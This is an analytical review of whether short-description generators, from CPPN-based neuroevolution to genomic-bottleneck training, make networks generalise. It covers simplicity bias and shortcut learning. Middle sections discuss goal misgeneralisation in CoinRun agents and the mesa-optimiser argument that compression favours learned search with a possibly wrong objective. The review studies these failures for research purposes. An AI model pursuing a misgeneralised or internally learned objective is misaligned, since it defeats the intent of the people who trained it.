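"Unless feature 7 is on" takes 4.3 bits because the language has a word for each feature. If the 1,024 situations were given new ten-digit binary labels at random, and the language had words for those digits instead, a rule about one digit would be short even though it picked out 512 situations with nothing else in common. The rule about feature 7 would be nearly as long as the whole table. The length of a rule's shortest description in two general-purpose programming languages differs by at most the length of a program that translates one language into the other. This limit is somewhat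 reassuring for very long descriptions, but much less so for a generator of a few hundred bits, because the translator could be longer than the generator.

So it matters which networks a generator can describe briefly. A cosine generator can briefly describe weights that vary smoothly across the matrix. A random-number generator with a 32-bit seed can produce a billion weights with no visible pattern.

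The simplicity of a network's weights also differs from the simplicity of the function it computes. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025) defines the description length of a function as that of the shortest hypothesis that computes it, which can be far less than the description length of a given set of weights. For example, if the last layer of a network is all zeros, the output is constant, however intricate the other layers are. It is safer to infer a simple function from simple weights, since short weights together with the network's layout are already a short description of the function. But a function with a short description needn't treat similar situations alike. The rule "act if an odd number of features are on" takes only a few bits and applies to every situation, yet changing any one feature reverses the decision, so it would be a very poor guess about most real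 traits.

*Neural Redshift* (Teney, Hartmann and colleagues, 2024) examined the functions that untrained networks compute when their weights are random. Most modern networks use units like the ReLU, which outputs zero for a negative input and otherwise passes the input on unchanged. With ReLUs, almost every random network computed a smooth, compressible function, whatever its depth. With some other units, such as sine waves, the functions became much more complex as the weights or the number of layers grew. Random functions from a network built out of waves of all frequencies in equal measure looked like white noise. Adding more units to each layer had no effect. Since the weights had no pattern, the simple functions came from the way the network turns weights into behaviour. Even the 32-bit seed would probably give a simple function in a ReLU network, though that function is unlikely to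 be useful.

How much a small generator helps therefore depends on the language it is written in. For the four-legged walker, a language that can express "repeat this controller for each leg" makes the good solution short. Finding out whether real encodings do this requires experiments.

### What a bottleneck adds to ordinary training

If standard networks are already biased towards simple functions, a bottleneck adds less. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023), in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, measured this bias in a world slightly smaller than the one above, with seven yes-or-no inputs and so 128 situations. They trained ordinary networks on 64 of these situations and tested them on the other 64. About 2 × 10¹⁹ functions fit any such training set perfectly, and a learner that picks one at random does no better than chance on the test. The networks did far better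 than chance when the function they had to learn was simple.

Mingard and colleagues tested whether the preference for simplicity was responsible by weakening it, which they did by starting networks with a certain type of unit from larger random weights. The altered networks still fitted the training data perfectly but made many more mistakes on simple targets. Both kinds of network did badly on very complex targets.

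They also tried something close to a bottleneck by discarding every function above a maximum complexity. When the maximum was below the complexity of the target, the learners usually couldn't fit the training data. When it was above, the random learner's error grew steadily as the maximum rose, so a tight limit helped that learner a lot. The choice of limit made little difference to the ordinary network, because it seldom learned a needlessly complex function.

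This is the best evidence that a bottleneck could be redundant, but it comes from a world of 128 situations, and the limit applied to the function, whereas a small generator limits the weights. Language models provide similar evidence. In *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025) derived generalisation bounds that improve as models and their training data grow together, partly because larger models lose less when their weights are stored at lower precision. A large network with separately trained weights may therefore already have a short description relative to its data. A bottleneck could still help if its description language suits the task better than the network's own, as with the repeated legs. The benefit would then come from the choice of language, and shortening the description further might add nothing.

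### When the simplest rule is a shortcut

A short description may also produce a general rule that is the wrong one. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) stacked two small pictures to make each training image. Images in one class had a handwritten 0 above a car, and those in the other had a handwritten 1 above a truck. Either picture was enough to tell the classes apart, and one standard network got 95.4% right from the vehicles alone. But all four standard networks trained on the stacked images used only the digits. Shuffling the vehicles between images did not change their answers, while shuffling the digits reduced them to guessing. For someone who wanted a vehicle detector, such a network has a disposition with breadth and unity but the wrong content.

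The bias persisted even when the simple feature was less accurate. In another experiment, one feature could separate the classes with a single cut-off but was right only 95% of the time. Several other features needed six cut-offs each and were always right. The networks could learn to use these complex features when the simple one was missing. When it was present, they used only the simple feature, and their accuracy stayed at about 95%. Neither combining several networks nor training on deliberately altered inputs made them use the complex features.

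A learner that minimised L(H) + L(D|H) wouldn't have made this second mistake. The simple input gave no information about the class for one example in ten, so encoding those labels would take a bit each, or 1,000 bits for 10,000 examples. Five extra cut-offs might take 50 bits. Ordinary training evidently favours something other than the shortest total description, perhaps whatever it can learn first. In the stacked pictures the digit is always right, so even a perfect compressor would choose it. Better compression would therefore remove only the shortcuts that sometimes fail in training.

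One reply is that these datasets are artificial. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, point out that demonstrations of extreme simplicity bias relied on such data because "feature" had no general definition. They define it and rigorously establish the bias, but only for networks with one hidden layer. Milder shortcuts do occur in ordinary data. *Epistemic Regret Minimization* (2026) cites BERT, a language model that was supposed to judge whether one sentence follows from another but relied on cues such as how many words they shared. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) finds that the bias can do harm even without any obvious shortcut, when one group's examples are harder for a network than another's.

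Another reply is that better data can make the shortcut lose. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) works out when this happens for a simple linear model with one misleading feature and one genuine one. If the misleading feature agrees with the right answer in a fraction α of the training examples, it wins when

βₛ(2α − 1) > β_c,

where βₛ is the strength of its signal and β_c that of the genuine feature. At α = 0.95, the misleading signal wins if it is more than about 1.1 times as strong. At α = 0.6, it has to be five times as strong. If α is 1, the training data give no help at all, and the stronger signal wins.

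### The coin at the end of the level

The same problem arises with goals. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which it had to get past obstacles and was rewarded only for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved it, the agent still dodged the obstacles skilfully but generally ran past the coin to the end. Researchers use the term goal misgeneralisation for cases like this, where an agent stays competent but appears to pursue a goal other than the one it was rewarded for.

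A replication in *CoinRun* (2023) trained an agent on 100,000 levels. The agent then got the coin in 59.13% of levels where the coin could be anywhere, against a baseline of 55.50%, so nearly all its successes could have been coins it met on the way. Langosco and colleagues found other cases. An agent that had learned to reach a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. Another agent, rewarded for opening chests, learned to value keys. Its training levels had twice as many chests as keys, and when the proportions were reversed, it usually gathered every key before opening the remaining chests.

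Nobody measured the description length of "go right" or "get the coin" in these networks, which were ordinary ones with no bottleneck. Langosco and colleagues suggest that the agents may learn the wrong goal because it uses simpler features or gives more frequent feedback during training. If "go right" is the shorter policy, a compressed generator would make this failure more likely, because both policies earn the same reward in training and length would be the only basis for choosing between them.

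More varied training did help. When Langosco and colleagues put the coin in a random place in just 2% of the training levels, the agent became much better at pursuing it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that spreading the coins over the last fifth of the level was enough for the agent to find them anywhere. The two-part code suggests why a little variety can have a large effect. If "go right" failed in 2% of 100,000 levels, a list of its 2,000 failures would take about 33,000 bits, and the coin can surely be described in fewer. In practice, however, a little variety is not always enough. In a maze game where the goal was a piece of cheese, agents kept heading for the corner where it usually was, even after the researchers had begun placing it at random within a small area around that corner.

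*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proves that an agent trained for high average reward can keep the wrong goal if the situations that would expose it are rare enough. It proposes training that minimises the agent's worst shortfall from the best possible reward, and proves that this is robust where training for average reward isn't. The method can help only if training can produce those situations. The problem also still lacks a complete definition. Langosco and colleagues formally define what it is for a policy to be goal-directed but, as *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) notes, not how low its reward must be to count as a failure.

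### When the shortest policy is a search

"The agent's goal was to go right" describes the CoinRun agent's behaviour. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) asked when a network would represent a goal internally. They call a system an optimiser if it searches through possible actions or plans for ones that score highly on an objective it represents explicitly, and they call a trained network that does this a mesa-optimiser. They argue that pressure for short descriptions makes mesa-optimisers more likely.

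Their example is an agent that trains on a single maze. It could store the route, which takes 5,000 bits for a maze with 5,000 left-or-right choices. A program that searches for a way through takes the same number of bits however long the maze is. If the maze is long enough and the pressure for brevity is strong enough, the search program is the shorter policy, and it will solve every other maze too. This is the most favourable case for compression, because the agent gains a general ability from one training example.

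But a search program needs an objective, and the objective can be wrong even when the search works perfectly. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent that learns to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. It might have learned to look for doors or for red things. In a maze with blue doors and other red objects, an agent with the second objective would take an efficient route to a red object instead of a door. Its disposition would be general in every sense defined earlier, and that generality would make it fail reliably.

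Evolution selects DNA, which specifies the brain only indirectly. Hubinger and colleagues call this an information funnel. They say it puts pressure on the brain's structure to be compressible, which might favour mesa-optimisers, and that ordinary deep learning has no such funnel because it selects the weights directly. If they are right, training through a small generator would make internal search more likely.

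They also give a separate argument from variety. Suppose training has P bits of optimisation effort to spend on an environment with N kinds of case, each needing its own policy. Building a search that contributes x bits to any case costs f(x), and the rest of the effort goes into tuning the policy for all N cases. Each case then receives

(P − f(x))/N + x.

For example, if P is 10,000 and f(x) is x², the best x is 5 when there are 10 kinds of case and 50 when there are 100. A more varied environment therefore favours building a search more strongly. This complicates the remedy for the CoinRun agent, which was varied training, because variety may correct an agent's goal but also make the agent more likely to have one.

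Hubinger and colleagues raise several of the best objections to this argument. Search takes time, so a penalty on running time favours ready-made habits over working out each action afresh. A small generator doesn't impose such a penalty, but the network it produces may have few layers and little time to search before each action. Training also proceeds in small steps, and half a search program may be no better than none, so training might never reach the shorter policy. For many tasks, the shortest policy isn't a search. Simple rules are enough for perfect play at noughts and crosses, and "act unless feature 7 is on" is shorter than any planner.

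They also conjecture that the smallest circuit that solves a problem can't be a mesa-optimiser. This is consistent with their main argument, because a circuit has to include every component separately, while a program can reuse a few lines thousands of times. Like a program, a generator can write out the same piece of network many times with almost no increase in its own size, so a policy produced by a small generator may be much larger than the smallest network that would do the job.

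Hubinger and colleagues presented all this as theory and deliberately gave no experiments, because they expected mesa-optimisation mainly in systems more advanced than those of 2019. The CoinRun results don't settle the question either, since an agent that runs right out of habit could behave identically to one that plans its way to the right-hand end. Testing the claim about generators would require training networks on the same task with and without a bottleneck, then examining both for an internal search process.

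## Indirect encoding in neuroevolution

In neuroevolution, researchers produce neural networks by mutation and selection. They have often evolved the same network for the same task both weight by weight and through a generator, so their results test the argument from short descriptions fairly directly. Many of these experiments use a generator called the compositional pattern-producing network (CPPN), which Stanley proposed in *Exploiting Regularity Without Development*.

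Compositional pattern-producing networks (CPPNs) are inspired by how embryos develop. In a developing insect, chemical gradients indicate each cell's position, so a cell at one end becomes part of an antenna and a cell at the other becomes part of a stinger. A CPPN takes position directly as input, without simulating growth.

### From two positions to a weight

The experimenter gives every neuron a place, for instance on a flat grid. For each pair of neurons that the layout allows to connect, a program feeds their coordinates, (x₁, y₁) and (x₂, y₂), into the CPPN and uses the output as the connection's weight. If the output is close to zero, the program leaves the connection out. The CPPN is a small network too, but its nodes compute different functions, such as a sine wave, a bell curve or a straight line.

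*Constraining Connectivity to Encourage Modularity in HyperNEAT* (Verbancsics and Stanley, 2011) gives an example with a single node, Gauss(x₂ − x₁), where Gauss(z) is the bell curve e^(−z²). Three neurons at positions −1, 0 and 1 connect to one neuron at position 0 with symmetrical weights of 0.37, 1 and 0.37. The formula doesn't depend on the number of neurons. Between two rows of 101 neurons, the same node sets 101² = 10,201 weights, and every neuron in the second row gets the same pattern centred on its own position.

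A sine wave gives another kind of repetition. At positions 0.5, 1.5, 2.5 and 3.5, sin(πx) is 1, −1, 1 and −1, so one node could drive alternate legs of a robot in opposite directions. The same node could do this for forty legs.

Suppose that just one of the 10,201 weights ought to be different. The CPPN needs several extra nodes that together output almost nothing except at that one pair of positions, and the next exception needs its own nodes. Strengthening every connection from the right-hand half of the row takes only about one extra node. As in the earlier example with ten features, isolated exceptions take more to encode than systematic ones, but here "systematic" means following a spatial pattern.

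The HyperNEAT algorithm evolves CPPNs for this purpose. It starts with a population of minimal CPPNs with random link weights. In each generation, it expands every CPPN into a full network, runs the network on the task and scores it. The CPPNs with the best scores become parents, and their offspring combine the parents' links and mutate. Mutation acts directly only on the CPPNs, not on the full networks. It may change a link's weight or add a link or a node, so the CPPNs tend to grow.

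Some of these generators are very small. *On the Performance of Indirect Encoding Across the Continuum of Regularity* (Clune, Stanley and colleagues, 2011) describes evolved controllers for a four-legged robot. Some of the best CPPNs had only 26 links for a controller with 800 connections, a ratio of about 31. But HyperNEAT doesn't limit a CPPN's size. In one experiment in *Improving HybrID* (Helms and Clune, 2017), the target network had 81 connections and the winning CPPNs had a median of 86 nodes, so they weren't compressed generators in any useful sense. The networks they generated were still much more regular than networks that finished evolving under a direct encoding, so at least part of the regularity must come from the language of the CPPN rather than its length.

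### How regular the problem has to be

Clune and colleagues tested whether indirect encoding does well in general or only on problems full of repetition. In their simplest problem, evolution had to match the weights of a target network with 81 connections. All the weights had the same value in the most regular version, and some fraction of them had random values in the others. The direct encoding did equally well on every version because it always had to find each weight separately.

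After 100 generations, HyperNEAT outperformed the direct encoding wherever at least 60% of the weights were the same. After 1,000 generations, it was ahead only on the fully regular version, tied at 90%, and behind everywhere below that. At 90%, HyperNEAT set all the weights to the common value within a few generations but didn't find the eight or so exceptions in hundreds more. The CPPN could have grown large enough to describe them, but mutation didn't find such a network.

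In another problem, each of 49 inputs had to pass its signal to one particular output and to none of the other 48. HyperNEAT won on every version with this many inputs, even when the targets were random, because every input still needed one link on and the rest off. Its advantage shrank and then disappeared as Clune and colleagues reduced the number of inputs.

The walking robot is the most realistic of the three problems. With no faulty joints, HyperNEAT beat two direct encodings, and all 50 of its best gaits were coordinated. The robot either bounded with all four legs together or moved three together and one in opposition. Most directly encoded robots flailed and tripped. To make the problem less regular, Clune and colleagues gave some joints a fixed error of up to 2.5 degrees. HyperNEAT still did better with one faulty joint, but the direct encodings did better when eight or all twelve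 joints were faulty, though not every comparison was statistically significant.

They also ran a small test of generality. Each robot had been scored on six seconds of walking during evolution, so they removed the time limit and waited for the robots to fall over. Only the HyperNEAT gaits lasted beyond six seconds on average. A repeated stride that works once will probably work again, whereas a series of irregular movements that happened to work for six seconds may soon fail. This is a real advantage outside the training conditions, but the robot, floor and task were unchanged, so the test showed generality only to longer walks.

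In 23 of the 25 gaits where one leg moved against the other three, the exception was the leg at the far end of the controller's grid. When Clune and colleagues put a different leg in that position, that leg became the exception. Gaits that paired the two front legs and the two back legs appeared only when each pair was adjacent in the grid. So the layout, which the experimenters chose before evolution began, influenced both which legs moved together and which leg was the exception.

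### Putting the exceptions back

*HybrID*, an earlier paper, reported that HyperNEAT struggled with irregularities. The paper's remedy, also called HybrID, starts evolution with HyperNEAT to find a regular pattern. At some point, the program writes out every weight of the resulting networks, discards the CPPNs, and continues with a direct encoding that can change one weight at a time.

On the walking robot, the combination of HyperNEAT and direct evolution outperformed HyperNEAT alone by 5% with no faulty joints, 10% with one, 27% with four, 64% with eight and 44% with twelve. It also beat the direct encodings on every version of the task. When Clune and colleagues compared the networks before and after the switch to direct evolution, the large pattern was still there, and in some cases only a few individual weights had visibly changed. In one case, direct evolution had strengthened most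 of a row of connections in proportion, a surprisingly regular change that was probably possible because the pattern from HyperNEAT was already close to a better one.

Helms and Clune tried a version that keeps both encodings throughout. Each weight is the CPPN's output plus a separately evolved correction. A low-rank adapter does the reverse, adding a compact change to a full list of weights. The version worked well on the weight-matching problem, but on the walking robot it did no better than HyperNEAT alone, with a median score of 1.48 against 1.43. Switching from one encoding to the other scored about 2.6.

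HybrID's success is mixed evidence that compression produces general dispositions. It performs better because evolution can make isolated exceptions that the CPPN made hard to reach. This helps when an exception compensates for a bad joint, but the same freedom would let evolution fit an accident of the training conditions. After the switch, evolution can change each of the 800 weights independently, so the short description is only a starting point. The gains above also cover only the six seconds that evolution rewarded, so they don't show whether the refined gaits would continue for longer.

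### Four lights and four levers

*On the Relationships between Generative Encodings, Regularity, and Learning Abilities* (Tonelli and Mouret, 2013) reports the closest test of generality. It uses a simulated Skinner box, a cage in which an animal learns by reward and punishment which lever to press. The box has four lights and four levers. An association set states the correct lever for each light. Several lights may share a lever, so there are 4⁴ = 256 possible sets.

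The network has to learn whichever set currently applies. Its connections can strengthen or weaken during its lifetime, but only when certain "modulatory" neurons are active enough. Evolution therefore has to find a circuit that detects the reward, identifies the lever the network has just pressed, and adjusts the connection responsible. For each set, the program randomises the adjustable weights, gives the network 90 learning episodes and then checks its answers.

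Tonelli and Mouret evolved networks on a few randomly chosen association sets. Each run ended when a network could learn all of these sets perfectly, or after 4,000 generations. They then tested the best network on all 256 sets. This is a better test than the one used for the walking robot, because a network can learn every training set perfectly and still be unable to learn a set that was not used during evolution.

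They compared three encodings:

- The direct encoding had no bias towards regular networks.
- A simplified HyperNEAT used one CPPN for the connections and another for the properties of each neuron.
- The map-based encoding described groups of identical neurons, called maps, and joined them either one to one or all to all, with the same weight throughout. It had no way to treat one neuron in a map differently from the rest.

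The map-based encoding produced the most general learners, followed by HyperNEAT and then the direct encoding. With the direct encoding, general learning ability rose steadily with the number of training sets, but the direct encoding needed at least six sets to match the level the map-based encoding reached with two.

A rough calculation suggests why a network with separate habits would need so many training sets. With two sets, evolution rewards at most two levers for each light, so a network with a separate learning circuit for each rewarded pairing of light and lever could learn at most 2⁴ = 16 of the 256 sets. With six random sets, it would have circuits for about 3.3 levers per light on average, enough to learn around 117 sets. But if every pairing uses a copy of the same circuit, a network that can learn one pairing can learn them all. Most of the copies may do nothing useful during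 evolution. Tonelli and Mouret call this flexibility a "spandrel", biologists' term for a feature that arises as a by-product rather than because selection favoured it.

### Is symmetry the cause?

Tonelli and Mouret measured regularity by counting the ways to swap a network's neurons without changing its wiring. A network with no symmetry has only one, which is to leave every neuron in place. A network with four interchangeable copies of a circuit has at least 4! = 24. Every map-based network had some symmetry, as did 80% to 100% of the HyperNEAT networks. Among directly encoded networks, the share was 20% with one training set and 60% to 70% with more than six.

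Under both HyperNEAT and the direct encoding, the more symmetrical networks also learned more widely. Comparing networks within one encoding removes the other differences between the encodings. But more training sets produced both more symmetry and better learning, and the comparison seems to pool networks from all sizes of training set, so some of the correlation may come from the training sets rather than the symmetry.

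Two individual networks are more informative than the averages. One, evolved by HyperNEAT with a single training set, was highly symmetrical but learned few of the other sets, because its regularities were in the wrong place. The other, evolved by the direct encoding with six sets, had little symmetry but learned many other sets, apparently because a single modulatory neuron controlled all its adjustable connections.

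Symmetry is therefore neither sufficient nor necessary for good learning. The good learners all seem to use the same mechanism for every pairing of light and lever. A network can do this with many copies of a circuit or with one circuit that everything passes through. The directly encoded network with its one central neuron is the better example of unity as defined earlier, because a change to that neuron should affect learning for all four lights at once, whereas copies can be damaged one at a time.

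Tonelli and Mouret make two predictions that could settle whether the encoding itself or the regularity of the networks causes general learning. A direct encoding with an added reward for regularity should produce good general learners, and an indirect encoding with no bias towards regularity shouldn't. If both hold, the generator matters only as one convenient way of getting regular networks.

The task also suits the winning encoding very well. No light or lever is special, every association set is possible, and the maps group neurons to match the number of lights. The experimenters had in effect given evolution a way to refer to all the lights at once. The new association sets only recombined familiar lights and levers. The result is good evidence that the right description language can replace some training data, but much weaker evidence that a short description in an arbitrary language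 would do the same.

### When the situations call for different behaviour

Treating all parts of a problem alike is a handicap when the parts are independent. Verbancsics and Stanley used a task in which a network must judge the patterns on two small artificial retinas separately. Standard HyperNEAT solved this in at most 12% of runs. They then gave the CPPN a separate output that determines whether each connection exists, which let it keep the processing of the two retinas apart, and started evolution with a preference for short connections, which encouraged this separation. With both changes, success rose to as much as 91%.

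*Using Indirect Encoding of Multiple Brains to Produce Multimodal Behavior* (Schrum, Lehman and Risi, 2016) studies robots that need several kinds of behaviour. In one task, a robot must visit the ends of a plus-shaped room in a fixed order. At the central crossing it sometimes has to turn left, sometimes right, and sometimes go straight, although its sensors give the same readings every time. Other tasks combine moving out and returning, or following a corridor and collecting objects.

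Robots with one ordinary HyperNEAT network performed worst in all four tasks. At the crossing, some of them avoided turning right by looping round to the left. Robots with a separate network, or "brain", for each part of the task performed best in all four. One CPPN produced all the brains, with a separate output for each, and a human decided in advance when each brain would take control.

An older method also gave each situation its own brain but generated the brains differently. The CPPN received the situation as an extra coordinate, say −1 for moving out and 1 for returning, so the brains had to be related in the way that neighbouring places are. With the same human division of the task, this method did worse every time than giving each brain a separate CPPN output. In a third arrangement, the switching between brains evolved too. Each brain had a neuron that signalled how strongly it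 should take over, and the brain with the strongest signal controlled the robot. These robots usually beat those with a single brain and often did about as well as those using the older method. They generally fell short only of the robots that had both a human division and separate CPPN outputs. Some CPPNs produced nearly 20 brains, of which the robot used at most three.

Not all of the gap is due to uniformity. In the plus-shaped room, the program switched brains when the robot reached each target, while robots that chose their own brains couldn't sense that they had arrived. The human division therefore supplied information as well as structure. On the task of moving out and returning, the single brain received a signal indicating which to do, but it still came last. Schrum and colleagues had no directly encoded robots for comparison, so the experiment can't show that indirect encoding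 is worse than direct encoding at this kind of task. On the pair of separate tasks, corridor and collecting, even the single brain eventually got a perfect score, though it took longer.

The experiment does show that one generator can produce several policies that have little in common when they run. Because the brains all come from the same CPPN, a mutation inside it can alter all of them together. But the CPPN plays no part once the robot is moving, so damage to the brain for returning would then leave the brain for moving out working as before. A general disposition needs a common cause in the agent, not just in the generator. Switching between brains also takes little extra description, since in the older method it took one more input to the CPPN.

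### Evolution's own limits

Work on HyperNEAT continues, though on small problems. In *Per-Node Activation Function Evolution in Indirectly Encoded Substrates*, Claret, O'Neill and colleagues (2026) let the CPPN choose the function each neuron in the final network computes, as well as the weights. They use a version of HyperNEAT that runs on graphics processors, and report more than 4,500 runs on logic problems, curve fitting, simple classification and the Tower of Hanoi puzzle.

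Their main test is parity, the rule from earlier that depends on whether an odd number of features are on. If k features are on, cos(πk) is 1 when k is even and −1 when k is odd, so a single neuron that computes a cosine can compute parity for any number of inputs. Evolution with sine neurons solved the four-input version in all 30 runs, after about three generations on average. With tanh neurons, whose output only rises with the input, it never solved the task, even when allowed far more neurons or given a population of 2,000.

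Yet tanh networks can compute parity with a modest number of neurons, and gradient descent reliably found such networks for up to eight inputs, so the obstacle was in the evolutionary search. Claret and colleagues also found that this obstacle disappeared on other problems, such as fitting a sine curve, where all 18 activation functions they tried succeeded every time.

HyperNEAT's results may not fully carry over to generators trained by gradient descent. HyperNEAT produced regular networks partly because evolution had trouble finding exceptions to the regular pattern, even when the CPPN could grow large enough to encode them. Gradient descent might find those exceptions easily. If so, the generator's size would have to be limited to keep the networks regular.

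## Training a network through a genomic bottleneck

Researchers can fix the generator's size in advance and train it by gradient descent. This tests compression more cleanly than HyperNEAT, which lets evolution find a generator of any size. The method imitates the genomic bottleneck, the limit that arises because a genome can hold less information than a full list of a brain's connections would need.

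### Too little room for a wiring diagram

Animals can do many things without learning them. Spiders are born ready to hunt, colts can walk within hours of birth, and mice raised by foster mothers of another species dig burrows like those of their biological parents. In *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn*, Zador (2019) argues that the genome must hold the instructions for such abilities, and estimates how little room it has for them.

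The human genome has about 3 billion nucleotides at two bits each, or 6 billion bits, which is less than a gigabyte. Zador assumes the brain has 10¹¹ neurons with at least 1,000 connections each. Identifying one neuron takes about 37 bits, so a list of all 10¹⁴ connections would take about 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits, roughly 600,000 times what the genome could hold even if all of it described the brain. In *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024) get a similar gap using rounder figures for the cortex alone, with about 10⁹ bits for the genome and at least 10¹⁵ bits for the connections.

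The genome of the small worm *C. elegans* could be a direct encoding of its wiring. The worm's 302 neurons allow 302² = 91,204 possible connections, and its genome of about 2 × 10⁸ bits could record whether each one exists some 2,000 times over. The human genome is too small to list every connection, so it has to be a compressed generator, made of rules such as "connect to your four nearest neighbours", which is enough to lay out a grid of any size.

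Zador suggests that a genome without room for accidental details may act as a regulariser, favouring wiring rules that are more generic and so more likely to work in new conditions. He notes that the wiring of the visual cortex closely resembles that of the auditory cortex, as if one generic circuit served for both. He also notes that a lungfish has a genome more than 40 times the size of ours, so ours could have been much longer, and its limit may be an advantage.

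The lungfish example is weak support. It shows that genomes can grow, but a long genome may have other disadvantages, and there is no reason to assume that extra DNA would help wire the brain. Innate behaviour can also be very specific. Rats have an inborn aversion to fox urine, which looks like a situational pattern, and the genome encodes it despite the bottleneck. In the earlier example with ten features, an exception for a single situation took 10 bits. The genome has billions of bits, so it can hold many narrow habits even though it is too small to list the brain's connections.

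### A small network that writes a large one

Shuvaev, Zador and colleagues turned the idea into a training method. They call the small network the g-network, for genome. The large network it produces is the p-network, for phenotype, the biologists' word for the organism that grows from a genome.

Every neuron in the p-network has a label made of binary digits. The g-network takes the labels of two neurons and returns the weight between them. HyperNEAT does much the same with coordinates instead of labels. In the simplest experiment, the p-network had to recognise handwritten digits. It had 784 inputs (one for each pixel), 800 hidden units and 10 outputs, with 636,010 parameters. Ten binary digits were enough to label any neuron in a layer, so the g-network took in 20 for each weight. One small network generated the weights into the hidden units, another the weights out of them, and a third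 the hidden units' biases, which are constants added to each unit's input. Shuvaev and colleagues left the ten output biases uncompressed. Including those, the genome had 1,973 parameters, 322 times fewer than the p-network.

The labels are part of the description language, and the experimenters chose them. A pixel's label gives its row and column in Gray code, a way of writing numbers in which consecutive numbers differ by only one digit. For example, 7 and 8 are 00100 and 01100 in Gray code, while in ordinary binary they are 00111 and 01000, which differ in four digits. Gray code makes it easy for a small g-network to give neighbouring pixels similar weights, which suits pictures. The hidden units have no natural order, so the experimenters numbered them 1 to 800.

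Training alternates between the two networks. The p-network starts with random weights and trains briefly on the task, in this case on 10,000 images. The g-network then trains to reproduce the p-network's weights from the labels. It is far too small to match them all, so it only approximates them. The approximate weights replace the p-network's own, and the p-network resumes training from them. After 500 rounds, the p-network should have weights that perform the task and that the g-network can generate.

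This initially failed for a nine-layer network, because a g-network with random weights produced p-networks that were impossible to train. So the program blended the generated weights with those the p-network had learned in the previous round. In round n, the learned weights made up a fraction e^(−n/20) of the blend, which is 95% in the first round and less than 1% by the hundredth.

Shuvaev and colleagues acknowledge that their method differs from biological evolution. What the p-network learns in its lifetime goes directly back into the genome, whereas an animal can't pass on what it has learned by rewriting its DNA. The researchers expect natural selection to have a similar overall effect, but their experiments don't test that, so any inference from these networks to animals needs further argument.

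The aim of the whole procedure is to minimise

J = E₀(G) + γH(G),

where E₀(G) is the error of the generated p-network before it trains any further, H(G) is the size of the genome, and γ sets how much size counts against accuracy. This resembles the two-part code L(H) + L(D|H) from the theory of description length. In practice, however, Shuvaev and colleagues measure size by the number of parameters, fix it in advance, and then minimise the error.

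They use the initial error because an animal has to survive its first days. In their simple model, an animal that acts correctly a fraction c of the time survives each step with probability 1 − α(1 − c), where α is the trait's importance to survival. With α = 0.1, an animal that acts correctly 94% of the time has a 94% chance of surviving ten steps. An animal that acts correctly 10% of the time and learns nothing along the way has a 39% chance.

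The g-network sets only the p-network's starting weights. If the p-network then trains further, every weight can change separately, as in HybrID after it switches to a direct encoding. The p-network's policy therefore has a short description only before this training.

### Digits, clothes and house numbers

Without further training, the p-network from the 1,973-parameter genome recognised 94% of new digits, against 98% for an ordinary trained network. With a 613-parameter genome, a 1,038-fold compression, the p-network recognised 79%. When Shuvaev and colleagues shuffled the generated weights, accuracy fell to the 10% expected from guessing. The g-network had therefore captured how the weights were arranged as well as their typical sizes.

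The results on digits don't show that this kind of compression is a regulariser that lets networks generalise effectively, which is how *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024), a review of what neuroscience could contribute to AI safety, describes it. A drop in accuracy from 98% to 94% on new digits means three times as many mistakes, whereas a helpful regulariser should reduce mistakes on new data. These digits also came from the same collection as the training set, so the test barely measured performance under new conditions.

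For a harder test, Shuvaev and colleagues took the compressed network generated for digits and trained it on pictures of shirts, shoes and other clothing in the same format. It learned slightly more slowly than a network that started from random weights, even though its features looked like edge detectors, which are useful for almost any picture. The ordinary network's features, by comparison, seemed to match individual digits.

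*Encoding Innate Ability Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (2021), an earlier version of the same work, shows that uncompressed weights trained on digits were also a worse start than random ones for learning clothing, so compression didn't cause the poor transfer. The same happened from clothing to digits. Shuvaev and colleagues suspected that both tasks were too simple to require general features. But compression didn't improve the transfer enough to fix it, even though the features it produced looked more general to a human observer.

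They got better results with CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten categories such as aeroplanes and cats. An ordinary nine-layer network with about 1.4 million parameters reached 89% accuracy. A generated network with 92-fold compression started at 76%, and one with 361-fold compression at 56%. This gave the generated networks a head start, but with further training they improved only as fast as the ordinary network had from the same accuracy.

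The next task was to read house numbers in street photographs. Starting from random weights, the network needed about 20 passes through the training data. Starting from the uncompressed CIFAR-10 weights, it needed only one, and the generated weights worked equally well. So the small genome had kept whatever made training on CIFAR-10 useful for learning house numbers.

Compression helped when Shuvaev and colleagues transferred only the first layer or the first two and left the rest random. With a generated first layer, the network reached 50% accuracy after about 3.2 passes, against 4.8 with the uncompressed first layer. Early layers usually detect simple features, such as edges, that many kinds of picture share, and a small generator may keep these while losing detail that matters only for aeroplanes and cats. Transferring the last two layers from the g-network made learning slower than starting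 from random weights. Those layers seem to contain features specific to the original categories, which the bottleneck evidently hadn't removed.

Shuvaev and colleagues don't show the same test with the last two layers uncompressed, so we can't tell whether compression made those layers better or worse to transfer. (The amount of compression in these tests is unclear, since the text gives 92-fold but the chart labels indicate the 146-fold network.) The advantage in the early layers may also depend on the pair of tasks. In the earlier version of the work, the researchers transferred weights from house numbers to photographs and found no significant difference between compressed and uncompressed weights.

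All these transfer experiments measured how quickly a network learned a new task. A general disposition would have to appear in the network's behavior before any training on that task. The edge detectors may be general components, but an agent could use them to carry out either a general policy or a bundle of narrow habits.

### Video games and a running cheetah

Shuvaev and colleagues also compressed networks that choose actions. In BeamRider, a video game about shooting down enemy ships, the ordinary network had 3.3 million parameters. Generated networks performed almost as well from their first game at 492-fold compression, and still performed very well at about 3,500-fold, which leaves fewer than 1,000 parameters. Space Invaders gave similar results.

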